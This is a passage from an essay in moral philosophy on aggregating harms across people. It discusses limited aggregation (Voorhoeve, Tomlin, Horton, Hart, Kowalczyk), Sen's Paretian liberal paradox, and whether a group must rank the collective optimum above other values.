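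Other defenders appeal to risk. In *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, Kowalczyk (2024) describes a shipwreck that leaves one passenger on a desert island and the rest on an island with a little water. A rescuer can take water to only one island. If the lone passenger gets it, every passenger will survive but have a migraine. If the others get it, they will be completely well, but the lone passenger will die.

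Suppose there are a million passengers and nobody, not even the passengers, knows who is where. If the rescuer goes to the desert island, everyone will certainly have a migraine. If she goes to the other island, each passenger has a one-in-a-million chance of dying and will otherwise be well. Passengers who accept that risk will all want her to leave the lone passenger to die. Their agreement supports adding up harms across people when everyone shares a risk equally. It is less relevant to Jones's case, because most viewers never work in a transmitter room.

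### Adding only claims that are close enough

Many people would save one person from death rather than any number of others from a very minor harm, but would let one person die to save enough others from being permanently bedridden. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a form of *limited aggregation* that gives both results.

On this principle, everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off she is to begin with. A claim is *relevant* only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The rescuer ignores irrelevant claims and satisfies the greatest sum of relevant ones, weighted by strength. If the viewers' claims are too weak to be relevant to Jones's, the station should rescue him.

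Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, found a problem with groups whose members have different claims. Suppose a rescuer can save either one dying person or ten people facing severe impairment, and the ten have the greater sum. Ten people facing mild impairment then join each side. On one reading of the principle, the ten who join the dying person count because they compete with severe impairment, but the ten who join the other side don't because they compete with death. The two groups of ten therefore receive different treatment even though their claims are identical.

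In *Always Aggregate* (2018), Joe Horton developed this into a dilemma that he thinks no form of limited aggregation can avoid. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) gives a version with four harms, from worst to least bad: death, paraplegia, losing a limb and losing a finger. Saving one person from a harm counts as much as saving two from the next harm down. A harm is relevant to another if it is at most two steps below it, so a lost finger is irrelevant to a death.

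| Choice | First group | Second group | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | Second |
| 2 | 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | Second |
| 3 | 1 death | 1,000 lost fingers | First |
| 4 | 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs | First |

If choices 1 and 2 are combined, the rescuer must save either both first groups or both second groups. One option prevents a death and 100 cases of paraplegia, and the other prevents five lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers. Combining choices 3 and 4 produces the same two options. But a limited aggregationist would prevent the lost limbs and fingers in choices 1 and 2, and the death and paraplegia in choices 3 and 4. Whichever option she picks in the combined case, she must abandon two groups she would have saved in separate choices.

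Horton concludes that we should always add. A rescuer who did so would save the fingers in choice 3, so the conflict would not arise. Hart replies that limited aggregationists can accept the conflict, because combinations do not always have the value their parts would suggest. For example, a bookend is worth more with its pair. The comparison is only partly convincing, because two bookends can do something together that one cannot, whereas a dying man gains nothing from sharing a ward with a hundred people facing paraplegia. Hart does reject versions of the view that abandon the dying man after his side gains more people, with more serious injuries, than the other side does.

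Kowalczyk's new puzzle supports the second premise more directly. A captain has enough medicine for only one of three islands. Without it, one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. Under limited aggregation, B can rank above A, C above B, and A above C, a cycle like the town's.

The captain is lost in fog. She is equally likely to be near A with B also in reach, near B with C also in reach, or near C with A also in reach. In each case, under limited aggregation, she should sail to the more distant island. But every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever island she chooses, and the longer trip adds a stressful delay. Everyone's prospects are therefore better if she goes to the nearer island. A limited aggregationist must either accept making everyone's prospects worse or reject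 the principle that an act is right if it would be right in every situation the captain might be in.

Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, responds to Horton's later objections about series of decisions by rejecting their assumptions about choice over time. Mann (2026) develops and defends the relevance test in a doctoral thesis. Neither full nor limited aggregation fits every firm judgement about these cases, but a group that refuses to aggregate must sometimes accept prospects that are worse for everyone.

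### Two readers and one book

Collective optimality can conflict with other values even when nothing is added up. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that even the weak Pareto condition can conflict with a very modest amount of personal liberty. In his example, two men, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of a racy novel between them.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
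|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy Prude's discomfort at reading it even more. Each man has the final say over whether he reads it.

1. Nobody reading the book is better than Prude reading it, because only Prude's reading is at stake and he would rather not read it.
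2. Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it, because only Lewd's reading is at stake and he wants to read it.
3. Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it, because both men prefer this.

Every outcome is worse than one of the others. Sen proved that this can happen under any rule that accepts every profile of preferences, satisfies weak Pareto, and gives at least two people the final say over one personal matter each. His proof does not use Arrow's independence condition. Measuring how strongly the men feel would not help, because the three judgements would still conflict.

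One way out is for the men to make a deal. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a blog post, quotes a version in which they agree that Prude alone will read the book. Both prefer this to Lewd reading it, and neither loses his liberty, because both chose to make the agreement. But once Lewd has promised not to read the book, Prude would rather not read it either. Someone might then have to check that Prude reads it, which would be hard to reconcile with protecting his liberty.

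The town could instead restrict the Pareto condition to each person's preferences about their own life. The men's agreement resembles Mongin's spurious unanimity, since Prude wants to protect Lewd from the book and Lewd wants to inflict it on Prude. This restriction suits private reading, but it would be less suitable for the charter, where citizens have good reason to care about other people's liberty and security.

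A third solution is to follow Nozick and treat rights as limits on what people may do to one another instead of using them to rank outcomes. Each man then decides for himself whether to read the book, so Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't, although both would have preferred the reverse. Someone who accepts this result thinks personal liberty can outweigh even a unanimous preference. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, List (2004) finds that replacing this idea of liberty with Pettit's republican account of freedom leads to a version of the same paradox.

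The example is a stronger objection to satisfying everyone's preferences than to maximising well-being. Both men prefer that Prude read the book, but his reading it may not make either man's life better. Someone who wants to maximise well-being could therefore side with liberty here, but only if liberty produced more well-being.

### From worse off to irrational

Even if overriding the optimum always made a group worse off, the third premise would need further support. A chess club can be a group agent devoted to promoting chess, and it can be rational without aiming at its members' greatest total well-being. Pettit thinks the people of a modern state are not a single agent. If he is right, there is no group agent that rationality could require to put the optimum first.

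A person can rationally give up some well-being for something she values more, and so can a group, unless its own good must be its highest value. A defender who says it is irrational for a group to knowingly make itself worse off is assuming that its own good must come first, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Appealing to results does not remove this circularity. To claim that putting the optimum first has the best results, a group needs a standard of "best". If that standard is the optimum, the group has assumed the authority it is trying to establish. If it is something else, the optimum is no longer the highest standard. Choosing a measure raises the same problem. A town that judges measures by the worst-off person's score will favour the measure that puts the worst-off person first, and one that judges them by the total will favour the total. As with the voting rules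 that each selected themselves, a town cannot settle which measure to use by applying the measures themselves.

The best reply is that every supreme value faces this difficulty. If Ana says liberty should come first because people ought to run their own lives, she is appealing to liberty. If she appeals to human dignity, someone can ask why dignity matters most. Circularity is therefore no reason to prefer either liberty or the optimum over the other, so the reply leaves the third premise without support.

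A value can still gain support by fitting people's firmest judgements about particular cases. People judge that we should save five people instead of one, which supports the optimum, but also that we should not leave Jones in pain, which counts against it. This test is more demanding for a value that is supposed to outrank all others. If people are sure that the station should rescue Jones however many viewers lose fifteen minutes of football, that one case is enough to show that the largest total does not always come first, though it may still matter.

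### Smaller roles for the optimum

A group can give the collective optimum considerable weight without ranking it above every other value. The simplest way is to treat it as one value among several. The town would then accept some loss of well-being to prevent wrongful detentions, but not an unlimited loss. This fits most people's judgements better than always putting the optimum first. But the town must then decide how much each value matters in each conflict, and its citizens disagree about that.

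The optimum could instead serve as a tie-breaker. If two charters protected liberty, equality and security equally well, the town would choose the one under which people's lives went better. This is hard to object to when everyone would benefit, but exact ties will be rare. And if well-being could only break ties, the smallest gain in liberty would justify any loss of well-being.

Even this modest role is open to dispute. Tomlin mentions a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which a rescuer can either save one dying person or save another and also cure someone's sore throat. The second option produces slightly more good, but Kamm thinks a sore throat is too trivial to affect a choice between two lives, even as a tie-breaker.

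Alternatively, the optimum could be a standard for institutions but not for individuals. A council spends everyone's money and should not favor any citizen out of friendship. Ana may spend her own money on her brother even if it would do more good elsewhere. Taurek draws a similar distinction when he allows that an army doctor with a scarce drug may have to give it to five soldiers, even if he would rather save a foreign friend.

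This division protects people from having to devote their whole lives to the group's total. But it does not answer Rawls, who objected to arranging society's institutions to maximise that total. A council could still produce the greatest total by always placing the burden on the same people.

One response, close to John Stuart Mill's, is to choose the system of rights under which people live best, and then let those rights prevail in particular cases. Prude and Lewd could each support a rule that lets adults choose their own books, and would have to respect it even when both wanted to make an exception. But if a right plainly does more harm than good, a council that upholds it is no longer choosing the best outcome, while one that drops it gives people little security that their other rights will last.

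The town could also write the most important rights into its charter for their own sake and let the council pursue the greatest well-being within those limits. That would suit decisions about road repairs and clinic opening hours, where the same people are likely to win some and lose others. Ana, Ben and Carla would still have to agree on which rights to protect, and they would need a reason other than the optimum for putting those rights first.
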